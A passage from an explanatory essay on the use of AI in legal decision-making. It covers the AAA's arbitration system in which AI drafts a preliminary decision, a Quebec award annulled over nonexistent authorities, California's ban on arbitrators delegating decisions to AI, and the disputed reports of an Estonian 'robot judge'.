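LaPaglia argued that his contract promised "a neutral arbitrator" and he got a chatbot. Users of the AAA's system can't argue that, because they agreed to an AI preliminary decision. They could still argue that the human arbitrator signed the decision without reviewing the AI's draft, but they would struggle to prove it. They never see the draft, they agree not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff as witnesses, and the AAA can withhold documents it considers confidential. The AAA could solve this by logging which files the arbitrator opened and what she changed, and giving the log to any court that hears a challenge.

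A log would also have helped in Quebec, where a court annulled an award in April 2026 because its legal authorities didn't exist. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, later told Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check (Mayer Brown, *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, 2026). If that is true, the court was wrong to infer that he had delegated the decision.

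The outcome of a challenge also depends on the country. Mayer Brown explains that in England, the losing party must show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently without the irregularity. In France, only a natural person can be an arbitrator, and a court might annul an award if AI had effectively replaced the person who signed it.

### California's ban on delegation

A California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, as Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*. The law does not leave the matter to the parties' consent. It also requires arbitrators to tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record, a rule that would have covered LaPaglia's complaint if he was right about the source. The law is less strict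 for lawyers. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes their part of it as a ban on "fully handing over core legal work".

The AAA opposed the bill. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* warned that an earlier draft would keep the AAA's tool out of California arbitrations, and by July the AAA's platform was not accepting binding cases there. The AAA's own rules call the AI's draft a preliminary decision, which sounds very much like part of the decision-making. The AAA could argue that an arbitrator delegates nothing if she reconsiders every issue herself, but doing that would eliminate much of the saving.

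Horton thinks a total state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements as written. Courts have not settled whether the Act also protects an agreement to use AI. A narrower law could require consent after a dispute begins and let both sides see the AI's draft. That would address the worst risks and keep a cheaper option for people with small claims.

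### Estonia's "robot judge"

Public courts can't rely on consent in this way, because defendants don't choose to be sued. Supporters of automated judging have often cited Estonia as a country that went ahead anyway. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated a report in *Wired* that the justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design an AI judge for small claims, with a human able to revise its decisions.

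In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article misleading and said there had never been a project "or even an ambition" to develop an AI judge. The ministry was looking for ways to automate procedural steps and reduce the courts' workload.

Estonia does have a more modest system. AI Justice Atlas' *Estonia* (2026), part of an Oxford University project, describes a semi-automated procedure for claims of up to €8,000, in which a computer issues orders based on the information the parties supply. Such a procedure doesn't need a language model. In a typical payment-order procedure, a creditor states what is owed, and a debtor who disagrees can object and take the dispute to a judge, so the computer doesn't have to decide whom to believe.

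That is a sensible place to automate, but a debtor's silence doesn't prove she owes the money. She may have moved or not understood the letter. The Californian audit of default judgments found some the court should not have granted. A system that issues orders automatically therefore needs to check the creditor's documents and give a debtor who learns of the order late an easy way to reopen the case.
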